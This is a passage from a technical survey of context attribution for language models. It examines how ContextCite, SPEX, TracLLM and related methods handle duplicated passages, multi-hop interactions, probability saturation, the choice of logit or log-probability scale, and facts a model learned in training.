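Researchers also use single-region masking to create the labels against which they test attribution. De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *DocAttriBench*, built a benchmark of about 296,000 question–answer pairs from eight existing datasets. For each pair, a program masks one element of the page at a time, such as a paragraph, table or picture, and measures how much the perplexity of the answer rises. The score of an element $Q$ is

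$$\Delta_Q=\log\rho_{\text{masked}}-\log\rho_{\text{full}}$$

where $\rho$ is the perplexity. The logarithm of perplexity is the average negative log-probability per token, so $\Delta_Q$ is a leave-one-out score divided by the number of tokens in the answer. It therefore shares the weakness of leave-one-out scores for duplicates.

The program labels the highest-scoring element as the evidence, but discards questions where that score is too low or too close to the second-highest. A question about a fact that appears twice on the page can be discarded for both reasons, because masking either element leaves the other visible, which makes both scores low and close together.

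The filter produces accurate labels. De Grandis and colleagues report that human evaluators found more than 95% of them correct for some of the source datasets. However, the filter appears to remove questions with repeated facts more often than others. Yuan and colleagues compared DocAttriBench with their own annotations of 145 questions whose evidence is on a single page. The benchmark had kept 68% of the questions without a repeated fact (78 of 115) but only 37% of those with one (11 of 30), so the share of questions with repeated facts fell from 21% to 12%. The gap in retention appeared for every type of evidence.

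This is a correlation, since Yuan and colleagues did not have the benchmark's filtering records. Many of the copies were on other pages, which the program never showed to the model. But facts with copies elsewhere were more likely to recur on the gold page. Their key words or numbers appeared in two or more text blocks of that page in 50% of cases, compared with 16% for facts without copies. An attribution method that fails on repeated facts may therefore look more reliable on DocAttriBench than it would on the original questions.

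### ContextCite scores for repeated facts

Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite on the text version of the same six-page inputs, using Qwen3-4B, 128 masks, and text blocks as the sources. The comparison covers 44 controls and 24 questions with copies, all of which the model had answered correctly.

The gold block had a mean score of 32.8 in controls but only 10.1 when another block repeated the fact. Together, the blocks containing the fact scored 30.6, close to the gold block's score in controls. The scores therefore indicate that the fact matters, but the credit is split among the blocks that contain it.

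This roughly matches the prediction from the OR weights of $1/2^{k-1}$ for a fact that appears $k$ times. The table compares the prediction with the measured means, as percentages of the mean score of a control's gold block.

| | Gold block | All instances together |
|---|---|---|
| OR, fact appears twice | 50% | 100% |
| OR, fact appears three times | 25% | 75% |
| Measured | 31% | 93% |

Both measured values lie between the two predictions. The 95% interval is 6.2 to 14.3 for the gold block and 23.2 to 38.9 for the combined score. Three instances would give 8.2 and 24.6, both within these intervals. Two instances would give 16.4 and 32.8, and the 16.4 is slightly above the gold block's interval, although the control mean is also uncertain.

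The agreement supports the idea that copies share credit but does not establish an exact OR. The number of instances varies between questions, and some copies may support the answer better than others. Part of the gap between 32.8 and 10.1 could also come from the choice of questions, because the controls are different questions and the raw scores are not adjusted for answer length.

Gold blocks also ranked lower when they had copies. The mean best rank of a gold block was 2.7 for controls and 13.0 for questions with copies. The OR function alone would not cause such a large drop, because only the copies would have any weight, and they would still take the top two or three places. Other blocks must have had effects too, or the fit must have given them scores by chance. Splitting the credit makes both problems worse because it brings each copy's score closer to those of less relevant blocks.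 The interval for the mean of 13.0 is very wide, from 3.0 to 29.4, so a few questions with very low-ranked gold blocks may account for much of the difference.

Individual rankings were not very stable either. The rank correlation between block scores from 64 and 128 masks was only 0.46, so Yuan and colleagues report only averages. A cut-off chosen for facts that appear once can exclude every copy of a fact that appears several times. Adding the scores of known copies would avoid this when there are two or three, but users cannot tell from an ordinary list of scores which passages are copies.

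### Tests with inserted duplicates

In real documents, it is not always clear whether two passages are interchangeable. Experiments with inserted duplicates avoid some of this uncertainty. For *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025) wrote questions about fictional places and people so that a model could not answer from memory. For each of 20 questions, the prompt contained two near-duplicate documents that both gave the answer, followed by eight that did not. Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, answered each question twice, once with each ordering of the duplicates.

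The duplicate that came first consistently scored higher, whichever one it was, although a pure OR would give them equal scores. Nematov and colleagues describe this as a position bias in the scores of the methods they tested, which included ContextCite, Shapley values and leave-one-out.

The wording of the answers may explain part of it. In the published example, the question is about the traditional greeting in a place called Blimpton. One document describes "touching elbows" and the other "the elbow-touch greeting". With the documents in either order, the model's answer repeated the phrase from the first one. The value function was the log-probability of that exact answer, so the document with the matching phrase would raise it more, even though both describe the same custom. The scores can therefore reflect the source of the wording as well as the source of the fact.

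Nematov and colleagues also tested pairs of documents that each supply a different part of the answer. One document again scored high and the other slightly lower, and they concluded that the scores alone could not distinguish these pairs from duplicates. The evidence is mostly qualitative, and the published example is weak because the model, when asked which two functions a fictional loom performs, answered only that it performs two, without naming them.

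A score designed to discount repetition can still give a repeated fact no credit. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) propose RISE, which scores each part of a prompt by how much information it adds about the output once the rest of the prompt is known. In their example, two people give the same directions to a café, and the first should get the credit while the second gets almost none. But their own mathematical result gives exact duplicates a score of zero each, as leave-one-out does, because either one makes the other uninformative.

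The paper's experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and added duplicates, paraphrases or overlapping passages while keeping the output fixed. In one test with 30 cases, RISE and a leave-one-out method had identical average results on both of the paper's measures. Both methods scored 0.01 on the measure of how far credit spread across overlapping passages, compared with 0.84 for a method based on the model's attention weights. A low score means that a method does not divide credit among copies, but a method that gives none of them any credit also scores low.

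### Which copy did the model read?

Masking cannot show which passage a model used when two passages contain the same fact. Suppose passages A and B both contain it. One model reads A and uses B only if A is missing. A second does the reverse, and a third combines both passages but can answer from either alone. All three answer correctly with A, with B and with both, and fail with neither. Their value functions are the same, so any score computed from those values is the same for all three models, even if every possible mask is measured. This applies to leave-one-out, Shapley values, linear surrogates and surrogates with interactions.

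Small differences in the answer's probability may offer a clue to what the model did when all the passages were present, as with the matching phrases in the Blimpton example. But they only show how much each passage supports that exact answer when other passages are missing.

*Cited but Unused* (2026) tested how well deleting context reveals which source actually caused a model to make a claim. It measures this by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Across six models, leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67. Removing the whole context scored somewhat higher, between 0.62 and 0.75, while a token-level method scored well above leave-one-out.

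With 64 masks on Qwen2.5-7B, ContextCite scored 0.507 (interval 0.413 to 0.605), and leave-one-out scored 0.541 on the same claims. According to the paper, redundant evidence keeps the drop from removing a source small, whichever source the model originally used. The ContextCite result comes from one small model, but it fits the argument that more masks cannot recover information that the value function does not contain.

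## What happens when an answer depends on several passages together?

When several passages repeat a fact, a model can get the answer from any one of them. A multi-hop question instead requires facts from several passages. The museum question has two hops because passage A names the architect and passage B gives that person's birthplace.

A model given only one of these passages can still assign some probability to the correct birthplace, so probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 are too simple. Suppose instead that this probability is 0.02 with neither passage, 0.05 with only one and 0.95 with both. The table shows these invented values converted to logits, which ContextCite uses, and the least-squares prediction for each mask.

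| Passages kept | Probability | Logit | Predicted logit | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.02 | −3.89 | −5.13 | 0.006 |
| A only | 0.05 | −2.94 | −1.71 | 0.15 |
| B only | 0.05 | −2.94 | −1.71 | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.71 | 0.85 |

The second difference of the logits is about 4.9, a large positive interaction. Adding a passage raises the logit by 0.95 if the other is absent and by 5.89 if it is present. The linear fit gives each passage a weight of 3.42, the average of the two, which is too high in the first case and too low in the second. It predicts a 15% chance of the right answer from a single passage, three times the true value.

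The usual checks would show little sign of a problem. $R^2$ is 0.79, and the LDS is a perfect 1 because the fit ranks the four masks correctly.

### When the effects do add up

Two-hop questions do not always produce an interaction. Suppose the model answers in two independent steps, first identifying the architect and then recalling the birthplace. If passage A affects only the first step and passage B only the second, the probabilities multiply and their logarithms add:

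$$p=p_{\text{architect}}\times p_{\text{birthplace}}\qquad\qquad \log p=\log p_{\text{architect}}+\log p_{\text{birthplace}}$$

Each passage now adds a fixed amount to the log-probability, so a linear surrogate for the log-probability is exact. If each step succeeds 14.1% of the time without its passage and 97.5% of the time with it, the answer has probability 0.02 with neither passage, 0.14 with one and 0.95 with both. A user still needs both passages for a reliable answer, even though their effects on the log-probability are additive.

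The next table keeps the probabilities for neither passage and both passages at 0.02 and 0.95, and changes only the probability with one.

| Probability with one passage | Second difference, log-probability | Second difference, logit | Weight of each passage, logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.03 | 4.94 | 3.42 |
| 0.14 | 0 | 2.72 | 3.42 |
| 0.38 | −2.05 | 0 | 3.42 |

In the middle row the probabilities multiply, and in the last row the odds do. The weights are the same in every row. When the two passages have equal effects alone, each weight is half the difference between the value with both passages and the value with neither, so the weights can't be used to tell how much one passage does by itself.

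For ContextCite, the interaction in the middle row would still be 2.72, because it fits logits rather than log-probabilities. The two scales are nearly the same when probabilities are small, so if all the probabilities in that row were ten times smaller, the interaction in logits would be only 0.07.

Long responses often have small probabilities, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Long responses also favour additivity for another reason. Suppose the model writes a sentence that names the architect and then gives the birthplace. Passage A mainly supports the tokens of the name, and passage B mainly supports the tokens of the birthplace, which the model predicts after writing the name. The log-probability of the response is a sum over tokens, so the two passages affect different terms, and their effects add up regardless of how the model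 reasons internally.

In the Antarctica example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, each of the two main sentences multiplied the odds of the response by a roughly constant factor. This one example shows that near-additivity occurs in practice and that two important sources need not interact.

### What an average over HotpotQA can hide

ContextCite also did well on HotpotQA as a whole. In 2024, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it on up to 1,000 of the benchmark's questions with two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They compared it with leave-one-out scores, attention weights, gradients and text similarity. With only 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat all four on LDS and on how far the answer's log-probability fell after they deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences.

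Later methods have outperformed ContextCite on this benchmark. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) gave each method 40 queries to Llama-3.1-8B per question. Deleting the sentence each method ranked highest lowered the log-probability by 0.521 for their own method, CAMAB, 0.475 for SHAP and 0.429 for ContextCite. The comparison slightly favours CAMAB and SHAP because they were fitted to log-probabilities, while ContextCite was fitted to logits.

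CAMAB chooses masks differently, but it is also linear, so its lead does not come from modelling interactions. After each query it updates its estimate of every sentence's weight, draws a random set of plausible weights, and keeps the sentences whose drawn weight is positive. Sentences that seem useful therefore tend to appear together in later prompts. For a two-hop question, CAMAB probably tests the evidence for each hop mostly when the evidence for the other is present, which is when its effect is largest. Pan and colleagues argue that one of the method's internal matrices captures interactions implicitly, but that matrix records only which sentences appeared together in the tested prompts, and the final output is still one score per sentence.

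A method can have a good average on HotpotQA and still fail on individual questions. If 900 of 1,000 questions had an LDS of 0.95 and the other 100 had an LDS of 0.3, the mean would still be 0.885. In the deletion test, a method that finds only one hop can still score well, because removing one hop is enough to destroy most of the answer's probability. In the worked example, deleting A alone lowers the log-probability by 2.94 and deleting both passages lowers it by 3.86, so a method that found only A would get 76% of the best possible result.

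Plots of predicted against actual values for single questions would show such failures. Cohen-Wang and colleagues published these plots for randomly chosen examples from three datasets and found linear surrogates broadly faithful, but they did not include HotpotQA.

HotpotQA includes human annotations marking the sentences that support each answer, and Pan and colleagues compared these with attribution scores on 200 questions. The top-ranked sentence was a marked one in 78% of cases for CAMAB and 68% for SHAP. When they took as many top sentences as there were marked ones, however, the list contained on average only 62% of the marked sentences for CAMAB and 51% for SHAP. Finding one supporting sentence is evidently easier than finding all of them, although the model may not have used some of the missed sentences. A ranked list also does not show which sentences belong together, whereas SPEX,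 a 2025 surrogate with interactions, found groups in HotpotQA that align with the annotated ones.

### Why a multi-hop question may not need every hop

A question is called "multi-hop" because of how it was written, and a model may need fewer passages to answer it than the writer intended. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) started with 1,000 questions from HotpotQA and 2,417 from MuSiQue. They discarded every question that their models could answer with at least one required document missing, which left 1,312, or 38%.

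This filter is strict because a four-hop question has 15 incomplete sets of documents, counting the empty one, and a correct answer from any of them removes the question, even if it was a lucky guess. The 62% of questions removed therefore doesn't measure how often a particular model skips a hop, but it does show that a question can't safely be assumed to need all its documents just because of its label.

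Sometimes one passage is enough for a model to guess the answer. If passage B is the only biography of an architect in the prompt, the model can guess that this person designed the museum. This may have happened with the King Crimson question. Steven Wilson's biography calls him a solo artist and lists King Crimson among his collaborators, so it might have been enough to produce his name, though not the title of his 2011 album.

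In other cases, the model learned one of the facts in training, so it needs only one hop for a question that may take another model two. If it learned who designed the museum, passage A adds nothing whether or not B is present. A's weight and its interaction with B are then both zero, and the linear surrogate is correct.

An earlier sentence in the response can also supply a hop. When ContextCite attributes one sentence, it keeps the preceding sentences fixed. Suppose the model writes who designed the museum in one sentence and where that person was born in the next. Deleting passage A then has little effect on the second sentence's score, because the first sentence is still there. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give a similar example, in which a response states that someone was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. The second statement may get no sources, even though it depends on a birth date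 from the context.

The choice of text to attribute can thus change the pattern completely:

- For a short answer containing only the birthplace, the two passages can interact strongly.
- For a full response that also names the architect, their effects on the log-probability can be nearly additive.
- For the birthplace sentence alone, with the architect's name already written, only passage B may matter.

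Long conversations with AI agents make the problem worse. In an example from *Tokengeist*, an airline's AI agent tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. This claim depends on an earlier message in which the agent combined the customer's health reason with an insurance field from a database lookup. Ordinary attribution gives its highest score to a cancellation confirmation that contains nothing about insurance eligibility.

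*Tokengeist* deals with this by repeating the attribution. It finds the messages behind the claim, then the messages behind those, until it reaches the original sources. On one of its two datasets, this raised the share of original sources found from 18% to 87% on average for the two strongest attention-based scoring methods. Language models produced the reference answers, so these figures measure agreement with the models' annotations. Repeating the attribution does not remove the interaction. The agent's earlier message still combines the health reason and the insurance field, so a linear score for that message has the same problem. Claims with several sources were the hardest category in the benchmark.

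Benchmark designers can make joint necessity more likely by splitting a fact across premises. *REALHOP* (2026) describes one way to do this. One premise lists a manuscript called *Winter Letters* under entry E7 of a catalogue, and another names Harbor Museum as the venue for entry E7, so a reader needs both to learn where the manuscript is on display. If both premises are in the same paragraph, an experimenter who deletes whole paragraphs will see a single useful source, while one who deletes sentences will see a strong interaction between them.

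### How models use the two documents

After filtering their questions, Meng and colleagues measured how much each document contributed to the correct answer. They removed one token at a time, recorded the change in the answer's probability, and added up the changes for each document. The document with the bridging fact accounted for at least a third of the two documents' combined total.

This result supports the view that models use the bridging document, but the shares cannot show whether the two documents interact. In the worked example, deleting either passage lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.05, so each gets a share of 50%. If the passages were duplicates and either alone gave a probability of 0.90, deleting one would lower the probability only from 0.95 to 0.90, but the shares would still be 50%. The evidence that both documents are needed therefore comes from the filter, not the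 attribution. Adding up single-token effects can also greatly understate the effect of deleting a whole passage if the passage repeats the architect's name.

Meng and colleagues also asked each model the two sub-questions separately. The results do not fit a simple account in which the two steps succeed or fail independently. Among the all-English questions that Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, answered correctly, it failed the first sub-question but got the second right in 7% of cases. This share rose to 33% for Chinese questions with at least one document in another language. Among the all-English questions Gemma answered wrongly, it answered both sub-questions correctly but failed to combine them in 14% of cases. A separate sub-question is a different prompt, so these rates are only indirect evidence of what the model does while answering the full question.

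A model can need both documents and still be much more sensitive to the form of one of them. Across the models tested, putting the bridging document in a different language from the question lowered the F1 score, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, by 0.83 points on average. Doing the same to the document containing the final answer lowered it by 8.49.

Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Modeling Contextual Passage Utility for Multihop Question Answering*, argue that a passage's usefulness depends on which other passages accompany it. They trained a small model to predict usefulness while accounting for the other passages, and it ranked passages better than methods based on relevance alone.

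*eTracer* (2026), a system that finds supporting evidence for the sentences of a response, provides a more direct test. Its model normally reads the context sentences together. Blocking attention between those sentences lowered the F1 score for its citations by 15.86 points. The paper attributes the decline in finding support to sentences that are sufficient evidence only in combination. Part of the drop may instead have occurred because the model was not trained with attention blocked in this way.

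### Pruning the context

Attribution scores can also help a model answer better by identifying passages to remove before it answers again. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, tested this on 4,000 HotpotQA questions. Their method, AT2, learns how well each of a model's attention heads predicts the effect of deleting text. They kept only the passages with the highest AT2 scores, had the model answer again, and compared the results with its answers from the full context and from only the two passages the benchmark marks as relevant.

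The two marked passages produced substantially better answers than the full context. Pruning with AT2 also improved on the full context, and by more than pruning with a ContextCite-style surrogate fitted to 32 masks. The marked pair's advantage shows how much the irrelevant passages distract a model, but not that both marked passages are necessary, because the experiment didn't test either one alone.

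Pruning can tolerate the errors in linear scores fairly well. In the worked example, both passages get the same high weight, so pruning to two or more passages will usually keep both. Pruning to only one leaves the answer with a probability of 0.05, however high that passage's score.

A greater risk is that the scores may explain a response based on the wrong sources. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that pruning can help when a model found the right sources but misread them among distractions, but not when it relied on the wrong ones. If a model guessed the birthplace from passage B without using passage A, A gets a low score. Pruning may then remove the only passage that could have shown whether the guess was about the right person.

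## Can a saturated answer probability be mistaken for redundancy?

A negative second difference is the usual sign of redundant passages, but it also appears when the answer's probability saturates, meaning that one passage alone brings it close to 1. Adding a second passage then hardly raises the probability, so two passages with unrelated evidence can look redundant.

Suppose the architect of the city museum was born in Rotterdam. One passage names the hospital where the architect was born, and another says the architect was born in the largest port in the Netherlands. Let the logit of the answer be −4 with neither passage, 2 with either one and 8 with both. Each passage adds 6 whether or not the other is present, so their effects are additive. The table converts these invented values to two other scales. The last column is for true duplicates, where adding the second copy leaves the logit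 at 2.

| Scale | Neither | One | Both | Second difference | Second difference for duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −4 | 2 | 8 | 0 | −6 |
| Probability | 0.018 | 0.88 | 0.9997 | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Log-probability | −4.02 | −0.13 | −0.0003 | −3.76 | −3.89 |

The first passage raises the answer's probability by 0.86, and the second raises it by only 0.12 because the probability can't exceed 1. The log-probability also has a maximum, which is 0. One passage brings it to −0.13, so a second can add at most 0.13, however strong its evidence. Only the logit scale clearly distinguishes saturation from redundancy.

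The usual checks, $R^2$ and the LDS, do not show which scale to use. On the log-probability scale, a linear fit to the independent passages has an $R^2$ of 0.69, close to the 0.67 for exact duplicates. The LDS is 1 on all three scales.

Logits suit this example because when two pieces of evidence are independent given the answer, their contributions to the log-odds add. By Bayes' rule, each piece multiplies the odds by a fixed factor (here about 403). A language model may not follow this rule and could treat a repeated passage as independent evidence. Two identical copies could then also raise the logit to 8, and the logit scale would show no redundancy. An interaction describes how the model responds to the passages, which may differ from how much their texts overlap.

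Whether the passages should be called redundant also depends on the purpose. If an answer counts as preserved when its probability is above 0.5, either passage is enough on its own, and a user deciding what to delete may treat them as redundant. With a threshold of 0.95, the same measurements show that both passages are needed.

### Interactions that survive a change of scale

Statisticians in other fields have long dealt with this problem. *Discourse on measurement* gives an example from psychology in which two factors have additive effects on the strength of a memory but interact in their effect on the probability of recall. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) defines "no interaction" separately for probabilities, log-probabilities and log-odds.

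According to *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, an order-preserving change of scale can remove any interaction whose lines do not cross on a graph. If each of two passages raises the answer probability whether or not the other is present, some increasing transformation of that probability makes their effects additive. The sign of their interaction therefore depends on the scale the experimenter chooses.

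Exact duplicates are an exception. Adding the first copy has an effect on every scale and adding the second never does, so the second difference stays negative. By the same reasoning, it stays positive for two passages that have an effect only when both are present. Reversals also remain reversals on every scale. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, a genetics paper, gives the example of a gene that raises a trait in one environment and lowers it in another.

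Even on a suitable scale, a negative interaction can have a cause other than redundancy. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that interaction scores do not show whether two features substitute for each other or one switches the other off. Suppose passage A gives the birthplace and passage B is a correction that withdraws it. The logit is 2 with A alone and −4 in the other three cases, so the second difference is −6, exactly as for duplicates. Here the linear weights distinguish the two situations, because A gets 3 and B gets −3, while duplicates get 3 each.

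### What the logit scale costs

ContextCite avoids the ceiling in the Rotterdam example by using logits. A straight line through the probabilities with neither passage and with one would predict 1.74 with both, but a probability can't exceed 1.

However, logits greatly stretch differences near 0 and 1. Raising a probability from 0.999 to 0.99999 adds 4.6 to the logit, as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.99, even though a reader would notice only the second change. Least squares gives both changes the same importance, so a passage that only makes a near-certain answer slightly more certain can get a high score.

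Raising a probability from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-5}$ also adds 4.6 to the logit, although the model would almost never give the answer in either case. Rounding causes another problem near 1, because single-precision arithmetic rounds any probability above about 0.99999997 to exactly 1, which has an infinite logit.

### The value functions of SPEX and ProxySPEX

Methods that estimate interactions use several value functions. For generated text, *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the negative log-perplexity of the original output, which is its average log-probability per token. Pan and colleagues use the same quantity for CAMAB. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which presents a later method from the same group as *SPEX*, gives the value function as perplexity in the main text but as log-perplexity in the appendix.

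The next table applies these functions to the two independent passages about Rotterdam, treating the answer as a single token.

| Value function | Where used | Second difference |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of the answer's probability | ContextCite | 0 |
| Negative log-perplexity | SPEX | −3.76 |
| Log-perplexity | ProxySPEX, appendix | +3.76 |
| Perplexity | ProxySPEX, main text | +54.3 |

Perplexity falls as support for the answer rises, so the signs are reversed and redundant passages have positive interactions. Reversing the sign or dividing by the answer's length does not affect $R^2$, but the exponential in perplexity does, because it gives most of the weight to masks that make the answer very unlikely. In this example, perplexity is 55.6 with neither passage, 1.14 with one and 1.0003 with both, so a surrogate can have a high $R^2$ while missing the difference between one passage and two.

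For sentiment classification, both papers use the logit of the positive class, meaning the network's raw output score for that class. This differs from the log-odds of the class, which, with two classes, are the difference between the two raw scores. If deleting a word lowers both scores by 1, the positive-class logit falls by 1 but the probability does not change.

Because of these differences, neither the size nor the sign of an interaction can be compared directly across the papers. Comparison is also harder because the papers may have used different models. Kang and colleagues used the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 for HotpotQA, while Butler and colleagues name an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 in their main text and the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 in their appendix.

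Saturation also makes individual results harder to interpret. In one SPEX example, a model describes a photograph of a dog playing with a basketball. The interactions between image patches that show different parts of the dog are negative, which Kang and colleagues interpret as redundancy. The patches may well be redundant, but saturation would produce the same sign, because once a few patches make the word "dog" nearly certain, the others can add little to its log-probability. Recomputing the interactions in logits from stored probabilities would be a useful check and wouldn't require running the model again.

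The choice of scale can also change which parts of a prompt rank highest. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) scored prompt tokens by Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. He scored them for the same output tokens on three scales, using 120 questions and one small open-weight model. The rank correlation between scores was 0.57 for raw logit and log-probability, 0.62 for raw logit and probability, and 0.47 for log-probability and probability. Some of this disagreement may be numerical error, since the scores for this model often added up to much less than the total change they were supposed to explain.

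### Long answers and alternative wordings

The logit removes saturation only if the answer's probability can get close to 1. A model can put all its probability on answers that name Rotterdam as the birthplace and still split it among "Rotterdam", "Rotterdam, Netherlands" and a full sentence. If the recorded wording gets 90% of that probability, the probability of that exact answer cannot exceed 0.9.

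The next table multiplies the Rotterdam probabilities by a fixed probability for the wording and recomputes the second difference in logits.

| Probability of the wording | Independent passages | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −6.0 |
| 0.99 | −3.3 | −5.9 |
| 0.9 | −4.6 | −5.4 |
| 0.01 | −3.8 | −3.9 |

A 1% chance of another wording is enough to create a large negative interaction between independent passages. When the answer's exact wording has a probability of only 0.01, as it easily might in a long sentence, the logit is nearly equal to the log-probability, so ContextCite loses the protection that logits give to short answers.

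Scoring only the tokens that state the fact, while holding the preceding words fixed, restores the original probabilities. ContextCite allows this because users can select any continuous part of the response. But if the preceding words already mention Rotterdam, they act as another copy of the fact.

In a long response, most tokens are largely determined by the text before them. If the model has already written "Rotter", the next token is nearly certain whatever the prompt contains. Nguyen found that the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution and the question received 25%, even though answers had at most 16 tokens. Holding the earlier tokens fixed gave a ranking of the prompt tokens that had a correlation of only 0.63 with the original.

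Averaging over tokens also makes scores hard to compare between responses. If only one token in a 40-token response depends on the context, a passage that raises that token's log-probability by 3.89 raises the average by only 0.10. Averaging doesn't change how the passages rank within that response, but this passage would count as minor under a fixed cut-off.

### Knowledge in the model's weights

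A fact the model learned in training acts like another copy of the passage, except that no mask can remove it. If the model can answer from memory, the value function stays near its maximum under every mask. The linear weights and the interactions are then all close to zero, so adding interactions to the surrogate cannot help.

Partial knowledge has a similar effect. If memory alone raises the Rotterdam logit from −4 to 2, a passage can then add at most 0.13 to the log-probability, whereas the rise from −4 to 2 adds 3.89. On the logit scale, the passage might still add 6 if the model treats it as new evidence, or nothing if it only repeats what the model has memorized. Measuring the log-probability with the question alone shows how much a passage could still add to it.

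In July 2026, Trinh and colleagues tested this by giving models new knowledge and comparing the attribution scores before and after. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on cybersecurity documents using LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions asked without context rose from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B.

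Their dataset, WMDP-Cyber++, has 1,987 questions from the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Each question comes with six passages, three from the fine-tuning documents and three from documents left out of the fine-tuning. A search program found candidate passages, and GPT-4o chose the most relevant ones and rewrote them as one continuous text, with markers to track where each came from.

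The study compares ContextCite with three other methods:

- AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out scores.
- TokenShapley compares the model's internal representations of the answer and the context.
- TracLLM repeatedly splits the context in half and keeps the most promising parts. It scores each part by its effect when added to an empty context or by twice its effect when removed from the full context, whichever is larger.

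Trinh and colleagues measured sufficiency and necessity on the original models. They also measured ranking consistency, the agreement between a method's rankings before and after fine-tuning. For this they used rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives half its weight to whether the top segment is the same. Each cell below shows sufficiency and necessity for the top-ranked segment, then consistency.

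| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.38 / 0.38 / 0.42 | 0.53 / 0.21 / 0.39 | 0.57 / 0.07 / 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.46 / 0.06 / 0.43 | 0.49 / 0.19 / 0.42 | 0.62 / 0.05 / 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.25 / 0.38 / 0.36 | 0.51 / 0.33 / 0.34 | 0.56 / 0.07 / 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.50 / 0.75 / 0.36 | 0.86 / 0.44 / 0.34 | 0.86 / 0.25 / 0.37 |

TracLLM found the most useful segments, probably because its two measurements together score both duplicates and necessary passages highly. Because it takes the larger of the two numbers, the final score doesn't show whether a passage was a duplicate or necessary.

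On Qwen3-32B, even removing ContextCite's top three of the six segments lost only 19% of the context's benefit, while keeping only those three preserved 78%. Removing TracLLM's top three lost only 44%, and keeping only those three preserved 100%.

The Llama results are less certain. For three of the methods, every sufficiency and necessity value, including those for the top two and top three segments, is a rounded multiple of one-eighth. This suggests that the context improved accuracy only slightly, so a few more or fewer correct answers could change these values a lot.

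#### Correctness as a value function

These measures use task correctness, while most context attribution studies use the likelihood of the original response. Trinh and colleagues argue that correctness tests more directly whether a model can apply its knowledge. It is also less sensitive to wording. However, correctness saturates more than likelihood does, because it ignores any support beyond what the model needs to choose the right option. If each passage about Rotterdam is enough to make the model choose correctly, correctness is 0 with neither passage and 1 with either or both, which is an exact OR. A segment can therefore have low necessity because the remaining segments contain different evidence for the same answer, rather than the same information.

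The study's combined score is the square root of sufficiency times necessity. A single segment scores 0 if it is one of two exact duplicates or one of two jointly necessary segments, even if the method ranks the segments correctly. A low combined score may therefore reflect the context more than the method.

Trinh and colleagues also report that the methods rank differently on correctness than on likelihood. For example, TokenShapley had the highest overall score on Qwen3-8B when they used the top three segments, but its LDS on HotpotQA was only 0.12. But the likelihood results come from different datasets than the correctness results, so the choice of data may explain some of the difference.

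#### Did the rankings become less accurate?

Consistency was low, between 0.34 and 0.56. Two random rankings of six segments would score about 0.32 on this measure, so most of the results for the two smaller models are only slightly better than chance. The study did not rerun the methods on an unchanged model, so sampling noise may explain part of the disagreement, especially for ContextCite, which uses random masks.

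Trinh and colleagues treat a change in ranking as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned the fact. This requirement is reasonable for a score that measures support, but a change may be correct if the score measures what caused the answer, since the fine-tuned model may depend less on the passage.

After fine-tuning, scores from the three methods that use log-probabilities fell, while TokenShapley's changed only slightly. The study's version of ContextCite fits log-probabilities instead of logits, so saturation could explain some of its decline. Refitting it to logits with the same masks would help show how much.

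In a final test, Trinh and colleagues adapted each method to label segments as known from training or available only in the context. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. But the test used only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without any context. For those questions, removing a segment from either group should have little effect, so even exact deletion scores would probably not separate the two.

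## How do Möbius and Fourier expansions write down what a linear fit leaves out?

A linear surrogate has one weight per source and no terms for interactions between sources. The Möbius and Fourier expansions have a coefficient for every set of sources. With $d$ sources, that makes $2^d$ coefficients, as many as there are masks, so either expansion can reproduce any value function exactly.

A Möbius term is an AND, which counts only when every source in its set is present. If $m(T)$ is the coefficient of the set $T$, and $|T|$ is the number of sources in it, then

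$$f(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}m(T)\qquad\qquad m(T)=\sum_{L\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|L|}f(L)$$

Game theorists call $m(T)$ the Harsanyi dividend. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, cite a proof that it is the only measure of AND effects that reproduces $f$ on every mask. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) calls this exact match universal matching. It holds for any function, even a table of random numbers, so it is not evidence about how a model works. The expansion is informative only if a few terms are enough to reproduce $f$.

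A Fourier term is a parity. Give each source a variable $x_i$ that is $+1$ when the source is absent and $-1$ when it is present. The term for $T$ is the product of these variables, so its sign depends on whether an even or odd number of the sources in $T$ is present. With coefficients $F(T)$,

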